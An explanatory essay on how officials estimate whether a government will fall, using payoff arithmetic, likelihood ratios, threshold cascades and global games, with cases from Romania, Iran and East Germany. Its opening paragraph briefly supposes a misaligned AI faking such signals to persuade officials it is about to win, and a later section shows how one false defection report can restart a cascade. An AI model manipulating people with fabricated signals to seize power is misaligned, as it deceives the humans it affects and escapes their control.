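# Signals elites use to judge which side will win a regime crisis

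## The choice officials face when a government may fall

A regime crisis is a period in which the people who run a state no longer take the government's survival for granted. It may follow a lost war, a disputed election or weeks of protest, and it ends when the government either recovers or loses power. Much depends on elites, the ministers, commanders, party leaders, senior officials and major business allies whose cooperation the government needs. Each of them can keep serving the government or defect, which means openly refusing its orders or joining its challenger. Before they choose, most try to work out who will win. They rely on signals, meaning anything they observe that changes their estimate of the winner. A newer question is whether a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could produce or fake such signals to convince officials that it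 was about to win.

In December 1989, Romania's communist leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, sent General Victor Stănculescu to put down demonstrations in the western city of Timișoara, where some 72 people died. According to Mutler, in *Romania*, an Associated Press obituary of the general, Stănculescu then returned to Bucharest and asked doctors to put his healthy leg in a cast, apparently so that nobody could send him out against the protesters again. The defence minister, Vasile Milea, fatally shot himself, and Stănculescu took over the ministry. On 22 December, with angry crowds now in the capital, he advised Ceaușescu and his wife Elena to flee by helicopter. He then turned on them and helped organise their trial, and a firing squad executed the couple on Christmas Day. Stănculescu later served the new government as minister of defence and then of industry, according to Thorpe, in *Ceausescu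 execution 'avoided mob lynching'*, a BBC interview from 2009.

Ten years after the revolution, Romania's Supreme Court convicted Stănculescu and another general over the deaths in Timișoara. *Romanian court jails generals* (Johnson, 1999) quotes the judges' finding that the two men had acted "with the sole purpose of maintaining themselves in the centre of power" and not out of fear of the dictator. The finding covers the shootings but not Stănculescu's change of sides a few days later, and he always denied ordering anyone to fire. But the motive the judges described would explain both his service to Ceaușescu and his defection, since a man who wanted above all to stay near power would serve Ceaușescu only as long as Ceaușescu looked secure.

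Most officials have some reason to want to be on the winning side, whatever their politics. Adrián del Río found in his doctoral thesis, *Should I stay, or should I go?*, that sharing spoils holds ruling coalitions together in *electoral autocracies*, dictatorships that hold multiparty elections. An official's salary, house and contracts therefore depend on who governs next, and in a violent crisis the official's liberty may too. Officials who believe in the government lose all this if they defend it until it falls, and those who despise it risk a treason charge if they leave and it survives. Political conviction affects how officials feel about the outcome much more than it reduces the penalty for backing the loser. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* was reviewed on the political science site Good Authority, similarly argues that coup plotters win by getting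 other officers to believe that the coup will succeed.

### The payoffs

A hypothetical deputy minister can stay or defect, and the government will either survive or fall. Her choice is easier to reason about if each of the four outcomes has a payoff, a number for how good or bad it is for her. The payoffs here are illustrative, and only their relative size matters.

| | Government survives | Government falls |
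|---|---|---|
| She stays | +2 | −10 |
| She defects | −10 | +3 |

If an official stays and the government survives, she keeps her post and perhaps earns some gratitude. If she stays and it falls, she faces dismissal, prosecution or exile. If she defects and the other side wins, she gets a position in the new regime slightly better than the one she had. If she defects and the government recovers, she fares as badly as if she had stayed and it had fallen.

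Let *p* be the chance that the government falls. Her average payoff from each option is then:

Stay: 2(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 2 − 12*p*

Defect: 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 13*p* − 10

Staying and defecting are equally good for her when 2 − 12*p* = 13*p* − 10, which gives *p* = 0.48. This is her break-even probability. Defecting is the better choice only if the government's chance of falling is above 48%.

A quicker calculation gives the same figure. If she defects and the government survives, she ends up 12 points worse off than if she had stayed (−10 instead of +2). If she stays and it falls, she ends up 13 points worse off than if she had defected (−10 instead of +3). The break-even probability that the government falls is the loss from defecting wrongly divided by the sum of the two losses, 12/(12 + 13), or 0.48. Tyson and Smith (2016), in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, use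 the same arithmetic for a regime's supporters, who in their model either support it or desert it. They reduce the four payoffs to one number, here 13/25, or 0.52. This is the probability of *survival* a supporter needs in order to stay, and it equals 1 − 0.48.

The +3 for defecting successfully may be too high, since opposition movements usually cannot match what a government hands out, as del Rio points out in *Under pressure?*. But lowering it to +1 only moves the break-even point from 0.48 to 0.52. Punishments have a larger effect. If the government doubles the penalty for failed defectors to −20, the break-even point rises to 0.63. Raising the reward for loyalty from +2 to +12 would have the same effect, because only the difference between the reward and the penalty matters.

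The opposition can also move the break-even point, sometimes in a direction it did not intend. A promise to spare everybody who served the old government might improve the outcome for a loyal official from −10 to −2, which would raise the break-even point to 0.71 and let her wait longer before changing sides. A promise that covers only those who change sides in time does not have this drawback.

An official may have no safe exit, such as a police commander who signed the orders to shoot. The challengers intend to try him whether or not he changes sides, though they may be a little more lenient if he does. His payoff for defecting to the winners is therefore −6 instead of +3, while the other three payoffs stay the same. Defecting is now worth −6*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 10 on average, which equals the 2 − 12*p* he gets from staying loyal when *p* = 0.75. Leaving makes sense for him only if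 he thinks the government has more than a 75% chance of falling. Even then he expects a bad outcome, since at exactly 75% each option is worth −7 to him.

### How much a signal should change the estimate

An official cannot observe *p*. She starts with an estimate and revises it as news comes in. How far she should revise it depends on the likelihood ratio of the news, which is how many times more probable the news is if the government is falling than if it is surviving. To use invented figures, suppose that senior officials send their families abroad in 60% of crises that end in collapse and in 30% of those that do not. News that they are doing so then has a likelihood ratio of 2. News with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both cases and should not change her estimate, however dramatic it looks.

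The calculation is simplest in odds, the chance of collapse divided by the chance of survival. An official who puts the chance of collapse at 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1:4. Each new signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Three independent signals, each with a ratio of 2, raise the odds from 1:4 to 2:4, then 4:4, then 8:4, which correspond to probabilities of 33%, 50% and 67%.

Reports count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Suppose that three colleagues separately tell the deputy minister that the head of the central bank has sent his family to Geneva. If one saw the family at the airport, another heard it from the school and a third from the bank's own staff, she has roughly three pieces of evidence. If all three heard it from the same driver, she has only one, because the second and third reports were bound to follow once the driver started talking, whether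 or not the government was falling. Each of those two reports therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and her odds rise only from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of 33%.

The deputy minister, who breaks even at 48%, should defect if the government has a 67% chance of falling and stay if it has a 33% chance. The police commander, who breaks even at 75%, should stay in both cases. He would need a fourth independent signal of the same strength, which brings the chance to 80%, before defecting. Counting the driver's story three times would therefore mislead the deputy minister but not the commander. If she defects because of it, her real average payoff is about −5.7, against −2 for staying.

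Most real cases lie in between. Her colleagues may have had separate sources but read the same newspaper, so each further report adds a little evidence. If the second and third reports each have a ratio of 1.3 once she has heard the first, her estimate reaches 46%, just short of her break-even point. An official in that position has good reason to find out where her information came from, which may help her more than another piece of news.

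The starting estimate also matters. An official who thought collapse only 5% likely would reach about 30% after the same three independent signals and would stay, while the deputy minister would leave. The absence of a signal is also evidence. If families leave in 60% of collapses and 30% of recoveries, their staying has a ratio of 40/70 and lowers a 20% estimate to 12.5%.

### Private and public, cheap and costly

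A private signal reaches one official or a few, such as a quiet word from a general or a look at the reserve figures. A public signal, such as a televised speech that breaks off, is one that everyone sees and knows the others have seen. Public signals can create common knowledge, where everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Tyson and Smith model a private signal as the true strength of the regime plus an error that differs from person to person, and a public signal as the true strength plus an error that everyone shares. An official's best estimate is an average of the two, weighted by how precise each is. If her private information is three times as precise as the public information, she should give it three quarters of the weight. Private errors tend to cancel out across a large group, but a public error misleads everyone in the same direction.

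In Tyson and Smith's model, well-informed officials respond even to a misleading public signal, because they have to act alongside people who know less and who will respond to it. Casper and Tyson (2014) reach a compatible result about protests in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*. In their model, elites "overreact" to a protest because it is public, responding more strongly than what it reveals about the regime's weakness would warrant. Casper and Tyson also found that protests had a stronger effect on coups in countries with free media. That fits the model, but countries with free media also differ from others in many ways that could affect coups.

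Some signals are also costly, meaning that they would be expensive or dangerous to send if false, while others carry little risk. A general who says quietly over dinner that things look bad has committed himself to nothing, and he may tell the president the opposite an hour later. But if he announces on the radio that his division has changed sides, he will probably face a court martial should the government survive.

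The likelihood ratio shows why a signal's risk to the sender matters. If generals grumble in 80% of collapses and 70% of recoveries, the ratio is 1.14, and grumbling raises a 20% estimate of collapse to 22%. If a general announces a change of sides in 20% of collapses but only 2% of recoveries, the ratio is 10, and the announcement raises the same estimate to 71%, more than the three independent signals did together. Such announcements are much rarer than grumbling, but they are stronger evidence because a general who doubts that the government is finished has strong reason not to make one.

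Cost and publicity do not always go together. A minister who quietly sells his villa at a loss sends a costly signal that only the buyer may notice. A government spokesman loses almost nothing by declaring on every channel that the situation is under control.

Governments know that officials are making these estimates. *Repressive agent defections* (2019) presents a formal model in which leaders repress partly to distort their agents' view of the risk of removal and so deter defection. Every type of leader in the model has a reason to do this, even one in serious trouble, so a crackdown is weaker evidence of strength than it looks.

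Six cues carry much of this information in a regime crisis:

- A foreign patron, an outside state whose money, arms or protection helps to keep a government in power, withdraws its support.
- Wealthy people and firms move their money out of the country, and lose by it if the government recovers.
- Soldiers, police and civil servants stop receiving their salaries, so that they discover for themselves how little money is left.
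- Crowds grow, and Johnson and Thyne, in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, expected protests to do most to encourage coups when they are nonviolent or close to the capital.
- Colleagues defect, and put their own careers and sometimes their lives behind the judgement that the government is finished.
- State media waver or change hands in front of an audience that includes every other official.

Del Río (2022), in *Strategic Uncertainty and Elite Defections in Electoral Autocracies*, followed the careers of 15,013 deputies and ministers in 12 electoral autocracies. Defections rose during economic downturns and when the government's control of the mass media declined. He argues that these conditions help would-be defectors join forces with discontented voters, but the pattern would also fit if elites took the conditions as signs of which side would win.

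### What the calculation leaves out

The table lists two choices, loyalty and defection, but frightened officials often look for a third. Stănculescu's plaster cast let him avoid orders without refusing any. Illness, delay and lost paperwork serve the same purpose, and an official who fears both sides may prefer them at almost any value of *p*. Fear can also keep officials in place after the calculation favours defecting. An official under surveillance, or with family in the capital, may think collapse is 80% likely and still be unable to act on it.

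Loyalty and ideology are easier to include, up to a point. Suppose guilt over betraying the government would lower the deputy minister's payoff by 8 points however the crisis ended. Subtracting 8 from both payoffs in the "defects" row raises her break-even probability from 0.48 to 0.80. If instead her orders appal her so much that leaving is worth an extra 8 points, the break-even probability drops to 0.16, and she should defect at a 20% chance of collapse even without a signal. If loyalty subtracts 13 points, the break-even probability reaches 1, and no news would persuade her to defect. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) describes some officials who share the regime's mission and others who are in conflict with particular orders because of their own ideology or the people they serve.

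A number is less likely to capture a moral refusal. Dragu and Lupu's *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* distinguishes three reasons why agents might not carry out repression: the threat of sanctions, a norm against it, and the expectation that other agents will disobey. An officer who refuses to fire on civilians because he thinks it is wrong is not estimating which side will win. Observers may be unable to tell him from an officer who has decided that the government is finished, so his refusal is a poorer guide to the likely winner than it seems.

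The −10 for leaving a government that survives is also too harsh for some countries. In electoral autocracies, del Río argues, politicians defect even when regime change is unlikely, because they may win policy concessions or become a "big fish" in a smaller opposition party. If failed defection costs only −2, the break-even probability falls to 0.24, and one signal with a ratio of 2 is enough to raise an official's estimate above it.

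A harder problem is that the calculation treats *p*, the government's chance of falling, as fixed, when it depends partly on what officials do. The deputy minister's departure raises it slightly, and many departures together may cause the collapse that each official was trying to predict.

The payoffs also change as the crisis goes on. In Leduc's (2026) model, protesters join a movement one after another, and punishment stops deterring them once the crowd is large enough to offer safety in numbers. Something similar probably holds for officials, although the model does not include them. The first official to leave faces the full −10 if the government recovers. The fiftieth is much safer, but the new rulers need him less by then, so his +3 may have shrunk to nothing. Because the table describes a single moment, it leaves out the value of waiting a day for another signal and the value of leaving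 early.

An official who chooses correctly can still lose the reward later. Stănculescu kept his place in the new order only while his allies held power. After President Ion Iliescu lost power, the general first went on trial in 1997, as Thorpe recounts. Years of appeals followed his 1999 conviction, until the court issued what Mediafax's *Romanian Top Communist-Era Generals Sentenced To 15 Years* (2008) reported as a final ruling in October 2008. He was 80 when police took him to prison, almost nineteen years after he had picked the winning side.

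## Why officials watch one another: thresholds and coordination

Each defection makes the government more likely to fall, so when the deputy minister should leave depends on what her colleagues do. Suppose ten senior officials keep the government running. While all ten stay, it has a 10% chance of falling, and each defection adds 10 points. The deputy minister breaks even at 48%, so she should leave once four colleagues have gone and the chance has reached 50%. The police commander, who breaks even at 75%, should wait until seven have gone. (Both numbers stay the same if the officials count the 10 points that their own departures would add.) A person's threshold is the number of people who must act before that person will join them.

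If all ten officials had the deputy minister's payoffs, two outcomes would be stable, one in which they all stay and one in which they all leave. An official who expects the others to stay faces a 10% chance of collapse and does best by staying, while one who expects the others to leave faces certain collapse and does best by leaving. Either expectation comes true if everybody holds it. Economists call this a coordination problem, and it gives officials a reason to watch one another even when they already know a good deal about the state of the government.

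### Hidden opinions and the revolutions of 1989

Officials in a dictatorship rarely know what their colleagues really think, which makes it harder for them to coordinate. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Cass Sunstein on Abrupt and Unpredictable Social Change* (2019), Sunstein recalls a former Nazi named Karl who, when asked about opposition, replied, "How would anybody know?" Karl explained that what a man said about the government depended on where he was and who was listening.

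In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran called the hiding of political views preference falsification and built a theory of revolution on it. Each person in his model weighs reputation and integrity. Reputation covers the rewards and punishments for publicly supporting a side, and the rewards grow with that side's size. Integrity matters because people suffer when they profess views they do not hold. The merits of the two possible governments do not directly affect the choice, since one person's stand has almost no effect on which of them rules.

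A simplified version of his equations shows where thresholds come from. Let *S* be the share of society that a person expects to support the opposition, and let *x*, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly he privately prefers it. If reputation and integrity count equally, supporting the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*) to him and supporting the opposition is worth *S* + *x*, so he supports the opposition when *S* exceeds 1 − *x*. Someone with a private preference of 0.8 does so when he expects more than 20% of society to join him, and someone with a preference of 0.3 does so when he expects more than 70%. If the government gives its supporters an extra reward worth 0.4, the first person's threshold doubles to 40%, although his private preference has not changed.

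In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. People there had hidden their dislike of their governments so well that they misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. The governments looked invincible, but opposition could grow very quickly once enough people lost their fear of showing it. The order of events in 1989 fits this. According to The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall*, marches in Hungary that spring showed that popular pressure could force negotiations, and Poland's opposition won an election in the summer. Students in Prague began demonstrating a little over a week after the revolt of 9 November in East Germany, and one-party rule in Czechoslovakia ended within the month. The Nation's article credits years of work by activists. Kuran's theory also includes activists, as people unusually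 good at detecting and exposing a government's weakness.

Integrity also explains why supporters of a failing government do not all leave together. Kuran contrasts his model with an earlier one by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people join the revolution as soon as it offers more than the government does. In Iran in 1978 and 1979, as the Shah's chances worsened, many of his supporters went over to his opponent, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini. But some held out at great risk even after the Shah had lost power. Kuran argues that the people who sincerely preferred the Shah found it hardest to pretend otherwise.

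Kuran's theory describes whole societies and needs some adjustment for elites. He gives people different weights, so that a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, but he assumes that even the most influential person has a very small effect on the outcome. That assumption is doubtful for the commander of the presidential guard, who may decide the outcome by himself and therefore has to think about which government he wants.

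### A chain of ten officials

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already described how thresholds combine across a group, using riots as his example. A riot gets safer to join as it grows, as a protest does in Leduc's model, and people differ in how much safety they need first. Granovetter's best-known illustration has 100 people, but it works equally well with ten officials whose thresholds run from 0 to 9.

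The official with a threshold of 0 defects without waiting for anyone. His defection is enough for the official with a threshold of 1, the two of them are enough for the official with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have defected. If the second official's threshold were 2 instead of 1 and the others were unchanged, the first official would still defect, but nobody would follow him because everyone else would be waiting for at least two defections.

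| Thresholds of the ten officials | False reports | Real defections |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 10 |

The average threshold is 4.5 in the first group and 4.6 in the second, so an observer who knew only the officials' average mood would expect the two groups to behave alike. A very small change in one person's feelings could account for the difference. The deputy minister's disgust at her orders lowered her break-even point to 16%, which would give her a threshold of 1. If she were slightly less disgusted, so that leaving was worth an extra 5 points instead of 8, she would break even at 28% and have a threshold of 2.

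The last row of the table adds one false report to the stalled chain. Suppose that after the first defection the officials hear, wrongly, that the finance minister has also defected. They count two defections, and one of the officials with a threshold of 2 defects. That makes two real defections, enough for the other official with a threshold of 2 to defect, even if the finance minister has since denied the story on television. The third defection is enough for the next official, and the chain runs to the end. Only one official has to believe the false report, and only until he defects.

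A wider gap between thresholds is harder to bridge with false reports of defections. If the thresholds were 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, it would take three false reports to restart the chain, and three officials would have to be deceived into defecting before there were enough real defections to sustain it. If the reports were denied after only one of the three had defected, the chain would stop, leaving him stranded with only one other defector.

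Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition for a complete chain. For every number from zero up to one less than the size of the group, more people than that number must have thresholds at or below it. The second group of officials does not meet this condition at 1, because only one official has a threshold of 1 or less. They also describe a group in which everybody has a threshold of 1. All its members want to act, but none will do so until someone else has.

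### The simplest global game

Officials in the chain move in turn and know exactly how many colleagues have left, but in a real crisis many have to decide at about the same time, on partial information. Global games model this situation, in which people gain by acting together and each sees the circumstances slightly differently. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme devised the approach in 1993. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used it in 1998 to explain currency attacks, and political scientists later applied it to regime change.

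The government's strength, *θ* (theta), is the share of officials who must defect to bring it down. An official who defects loses *c*, a number between 0 and 1, whatever happens, and gains 1 if the government falls. An official who stays gets 0. Defecting therefore yields 1 − *c* if enough others defect and −*c* if they do not, so an official should defect if she thinks the chance of success is above *c*. This means *c* is the break-even probability, which is 0.48 for the deputy minister.

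If everybody knew that the government's strength, *θ*, was 0.6, both outcomes would again be possible, because each official would be right to do whatever she expected the others to do, whether that was staying or leaving. If each official instead has only her private signal, only one outcome is possible for each level of strength, and the government falls if *θ* is below 1 − *c*.

The result follows from considering an official whose signal falls exactly on the cutoff, so that colleagues with worse news defect and those with better news stay. She cannot infer from her signal how her news ranks against theirs, so to her the defecting share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The government falls if that share exceeds *θ*\*, the strength at which it only just falls, and the probability of this is 1 − *θ*\*. Because she is on the cutoff, she must be indifferent between leaving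 and staying, which means that this probability equals *c*. So *θ*\* = 1 − *c*.

If every official had the deputy minister's payoffs, the government would fall if fewer than 52% of them could topple it. If all had the police commander's, it would fall only if fewer than 25% could. With the deputy minister's payoffs, a government that takes 60% to topple would survive even though all the officials would gain from leaving together, because each is too unsure that the others will leave. The shift can be abrupt when private signals are highly accurate. Almost nobody defects if toppling the government takes 53% of these officials, and almost everybody does if it takes 51%.

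The single outcome depends on officials being unsure what the others have heard, and a public signal reduces that uncertainty. If the news is precise enough, each official knows roughly what all the others believe, so she no longer has to treat every share of defectors as equally likely. It then becomes possible again for everyone to stay because everyone expects it, or for everyone to defect for the same reason. Tyson and Smith derive a condition for a more general model that shows how precise the news must be. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error. In the simple game, a single outcome is guaranteed only while the precision of the public signal, divided by the square root of the precision of the private ones, stays below √(2π), or about 2.5. If private signals typically miss the government's true strength by 0.1, a public signal that typically misses by less than about 0.2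 can bring back several outcomes, even if its error is nearly twice as large as theirs.

When the government's strength leaves several outcomes possible, which one occurs depends on what officials expect of one another. A conspicuous event can change these expectations. Rulers may also try to influence them, and Chris Edmond has studied a version of the game in which the government distorts the signals people receive.

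### Three reasons to follow a colleague

Officials can follow one another into defection for different reasons, though the chain of defections looks much the same from outside. *Threshold Models of Social Influence* (2009) gives two reasons that help explain why people join collective action: they want to belong to a cause, and they infer from others' joining that it will probably succeed. Another is safety in numbers, which Granovetter's rioters look for.

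Some officials leave after a colleague does because they learn from his departure. Suppose that ten officials each start by putting the chance of collapse at 50% and will leave if they put it above 48%. Each has one private piece of news, which doubles the odds of collapse if it is bad for the government and halves them if it is good. The first official has bad news, raises his estimate to 67% and leaves. The second has good news, which cancels out what he inferred from the first departure. His estimate returns to 50%, so he leaves too. The third can work out that the second would have left with either kind of news, so she learns nothing from his departure and is in the same position as he was. If she has good news too, she leaves. All ten may leave because of the first official's news.

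Susanne Lohmann's account of the 1989 Leipzig demonstrations and Casper and Tyson's model of coup plotters who watch protests both include this kind of learning. A cascade based on it can break easily. After one piece of reassuring public news with a ratio of ½, an official who has good news of her own would lower her estimate to 33% and stay.

Others wait because they need colleagues to act with them. They may be quite sure that the government is corrupt and unpopular, but it takes several of them to bring it down, and the police can arrest two ministers more easily than eight. Singh's *Seizing Power* is largely about this need, and *Power Lies Trembling*, a review of three books, connects his interviews in Ghana with Kuran's thresholds. Once five or six colleagues had actually defected, reassuring news about the economy would do little to stop this kind of cascade, because their numbers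 would protect the next official to defect.

A public event can give people information and also directly change what they expect of one another, and the two effects are hard to separate in practice. Bueno de Mesquita (2017) models a revolutionary vanguard that commits public violence before the population decides whether to rise. People in the model need others to join them, but he assumes that the violence cannot directly change what they expect of one another, so any effect must come from the information it carries. He makes this assumption for clarity, and actual violence probably has both effects.

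The mechanism in Kuran's equations is fear for one's reputation. An official may be sure the government will survive and need no protection, yet still dislike being the last person in his circle to defend it. If his circle consists of loyalists, the same fear can keep him on the government's side.

The colleague who matters most should depend on the official's reason for watching. An official who is trying to learn should pay most attention to the colleague with the best information, perhaps the head of the central bank. One who needs others to move with him should care more about the commander of the nearest armoured brigade, and one worried about reputation may care most about an old friend or a brother-in-law. Reactions to a secret should also differ. If a deputy minister discovers that the intelligence chief is secretly negotiating with the opposition, she has learned something important,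 but the talks put her under no social pressure and offer her little protection.

### Supporters, past coups and purges

The models so far have one group of people deciding whether to move. Tyson and Smith model two groups. The government's opponents decide whether to rebel, and its supporters decide whether to go on helping it. The government survives if *w* + *λE* is greater than *R*, where *w* is the strength it has without anybody's active help, *E* is the share of supporters who stay, *λ* (lambda) is the weight of supporters relative to opponents, and *R* is the share of opponents who rebel. If *w* is 0.3 and *λ* is 0.5, overthrowing the government takes 80% of the opponents when all the supporters stay, 55% when half of them desert, and 30% when all desert.

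Each group therefore has to guess what the other will do. Opponents are bolder if they expect officials to desert, and officials are likelier to desert if they expect a large rebellion. Tyson and Smith conclude that harsher punishment of protesters both deters them and makes officials readier to stay, since officials then expect fewer protesters. Paying officials more also discourages protesters. The government can partly substitute one policy for the other. Repression is more effective when the group of supporters is small, and rewards are more effective when it is large.

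*Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models the military as many officers who want to join a coup only if others do. When a government has survived earlier attempts to overthrow it, it becomes common knowledge that the government is relatively strong. The officers may then stop plotting no matter how dissatisfied they become, because none expects any other to rebel. The model also allows outcomes in which coups occur later, so surviving past attempts does not guarantee that a government will be safe.

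LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup?* associates a coup in the past five years with an increase of about 10 percentage points in the predicted risk of another, which seems to contradict Little. But a country that has recently had a coup may well have a new government because of it, and Little gives several reasons why new governments are prone to coups. Countries with deep problems also tend to have repeated coups for reasons unrelated to what officers learn. To use past coups as a signal, an official needs to know whether the present government survived one or came to power through it.

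Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, a working paper with a formal model, assumes that the winners purge the losers. Capozza argues that the prospect of a purge makes people in the middle move early instead of letting others take the risks and sharing the benefits afterwards. The payoff table gives a similar result. If the challengers make it known that they will treat anybody who waited as an enemy, the deputy minister's payoff for staying with a government that falls might drop from −10 to −20. Her break-even probability would then go from 0.48 to 0.34, and she would need three colleagues to leave before her instead of four.

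Capozza finds that a reputation for savagery helps a coup only up to a point, because officers will not join a junta they fear too much. In the table, too, if the deputy minister expects such rulers to treat their recruits so badly that even a well-timed defection is worth −10, her break-even probability rises to 0.55 and she waits for five colleagues. Such fear is reasonable, since research shows that dictators purge military elites after coups. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, start from this research and argue that dictators choose their victims according to the costs and benefits to themselves.

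Capozza also argues that plotters strike at the first moment when their chances justify the risk of hanging. The success rate of coups, which he puts near one half, therefore reflects how much risk plotters will accept and is poor evidence of how weak the governments were. In his model, defectors count for their arms, command and proximity to the seat of power rather than their number, so ten officials with none of these would matter less than one colonel with tanks near the palace.

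### Explaining a surprise and predicting one

Kuran's main evidence is that people with every reason to foresee a revolution failed to do so. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah went into exile, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. Khomeini was declaring in public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would put out the fire. Two days before the Russian monarchy ended in 1917, Tsarina Alexandra dismissed the general strike in the capital as a hooligan movement whose members would probably all stay at home if the weather were very cold.

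Hidden thresholds would produce surprises like these, but so would accidents that no theory could predict, or wishful thinking by the Tsarina. Kuran also covers only revolutions that came as a surprise, so his cases cannot show how often governments with hidden opponents survive. An official who wants to know whether her own government will fall needs to look at both governments that fell and governments that survived.

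Threshold explanations are hard to test because thresholds become visible only when people act on them. If a government collapses, an analyst can always say that thresholds were low enough, and if it survives, that a gap between thresholds stopped the defections. An official may not know her own threshold until several colleagues have left. Kuran accepts much of this, and *Now out of Never* predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise the world. Tyson and Smith reach a related conclusion by a different argument. Better public information improves an analyst's forecast only until it makes several outcomes possible. After that, the analyst also needs to know which outcome people expect.

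*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) reports computer simulations designed to test Kuran's explanation of why political cascades are possible but rare, using a more precise and elaborate version of his theory. An experiment with human subjects found a sharp tipping point. The researcher Damon Centola explains in Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* that in one group of 20 people who shared a social convention, four dissenters had no effect, while in another, five dissenters converted everybody. This is good evidence that one extra person can matter a great deal. However, the participants did not risk prison, and there is no reason to think that 25% is also the right figure for a cabinet or a general staff.

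Macy and Evtushenko point out that the chain stalls because everybody applies his threshold exactly, whereas real people misjudge, lose their tempers or act on a whim. They replaced the strict rule with a probability of joining that rises smoothly as the number of participants approaches a person's threshold. In the 100-person version of the example, with the lower of their two main noise settings, each of the two people with a threshold of 2 has about a 45% chance of joining in any round even though only one person has acted, so the chain is likely to restart on its own. They found that most of the unpredictability disappeared, and that a little randomness could even start a movement in a group with nobody willing to go first.

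The correction probably matters less for elites, since Macy and Evtushenko also found that chance has a larger effect in larger groups. With ten officials, a shortfall of one person is a tenth of the group, and the same formula gives each of the two waiting officials only about a 12% chance of moving in a round. Officials who could be executed for a mistake may also act on impulse less often than the formula assumes.

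Kuran's theory would also explain why revolutionary governments regularly turn to repression and indoctrination, including against people who risked their lives for the revolution. He suggests that the new leaders remember how quickly their predecessors' support collapsed and fear that any opposition they tolerated would become unstoppable. New rulers have other motives, including rivalry and revenge.

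## When a foreign patron withdraws support

Officials in a regime crisis also watch outsiders, because their colleagues hide what they think. The most important outsider is often the government's foreign patron. Patron withdrawal means that the patron ends, or makes clear that it will end, the support that helps keep the government in power.

Sanctions, criticism and neutrality can look like withdrawal. A state that never helped the government can impose sanctions, so they may hurt officials without changing anyone's hopes of a rescue. Criticism leaves the support in place. In October 1985 President Ronald Reagan sent his friend Senator Paul Laxalt to Manila to press the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, for reforms. According to a press clipping in CIA files, American officials were worried about corruption, a growing insurgency and an economy that had shrunk by 5.5% the year before.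 But a spokesman still called the Philippines an ally of long standing. A patron that becomes neutral has withdrawn a guarantee, but neutrality changes little when it comes from a state that never supported the government.

A patron's withdrawal leaves the government with less money and fewer weapons, which officials discover gradually as fuel and ammunition run short. It also removes the prospect of a rescue if order collapses, which can matter at once, even while shipments continue. Finally, it is a judgement on the government by a well-informed outsider with an embassy, an intelligence service and often advisers inside the army.

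Losing the patron's money and protection actually weakens the government. In the example of ten officials, suppose that, before anyone defects, the patron's departure raises the chance of collapse from 10% to 30%. The deputy minister will then defect after two colleagues have done so instead of four, and the police commander after five instead of seven.

A patron's judgement that a government will fall is evidence for officials, and it is stronger evidence if patrons rarely abandon governments that survive. Suppose that patrons withdraw in 40% of crises that end in collapse and in 10% of the others. Withdrawal is then four times as likely in a crisis that ends in collapse, so an official who had put the chance of collapse at 20% should raise it to 50%. But if a patron leaves because it has run out of money at home, its withdrawal reflects no judgement about the government, and officials should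 count only the loss of material support.

### East Germany in 1989

Hertle's *The Fall of the Wall* describes the East German state as resting on a Soviet military, economic and political guarantee. Soviet forces put down an uprising there in 1953. After they invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev justified intervention wherever communist rule was in danger, a position Western writers called the Brezhnev Doctrine.

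The economic part of the guarantee weakened first. The Soviet Union cut crude oil deliveries to East Germany from 1982, and West German loans helped fill the gap. On 16 May 1989 Gerhard Schürer, the head of state planning, told a small circle of party leaders that the country's debt to the West was growing by 500 million Valutamarks (its unit for counting Western currency) every month, and that it would be insolvent by 1991.

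Kramer's *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc* draws on Soviet archives to show that in the spring of 1989 the Politburo, the Soviet party's ruling committee, secretly decided not to intervene militarily in Eastern Europe, whatever happened to the governments there. The Politburo also decided not to tell the allied leaders, even confidentially, for fear of demoralising them. These leaders, whose survival depended most on the decision, had to infer it from public events.

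Historians disagree about when the Soviet Union began to withdraw support from its allies. Hertle puts the first step in November 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told allied party leaders that each party was independent and responsible to its own people. Kramer finds no record from 1985 to 1988 in which Gorbachev told them, or even hinted, that the Soviet Union would stop defending communist rule. The two accounts are easier to reconcile given that East German officials could have learned little from Gorbachev's words about whether he would intervene. In October 1956, the Soviet government had promised to respect its allies' sovereignty, and days later its tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising.

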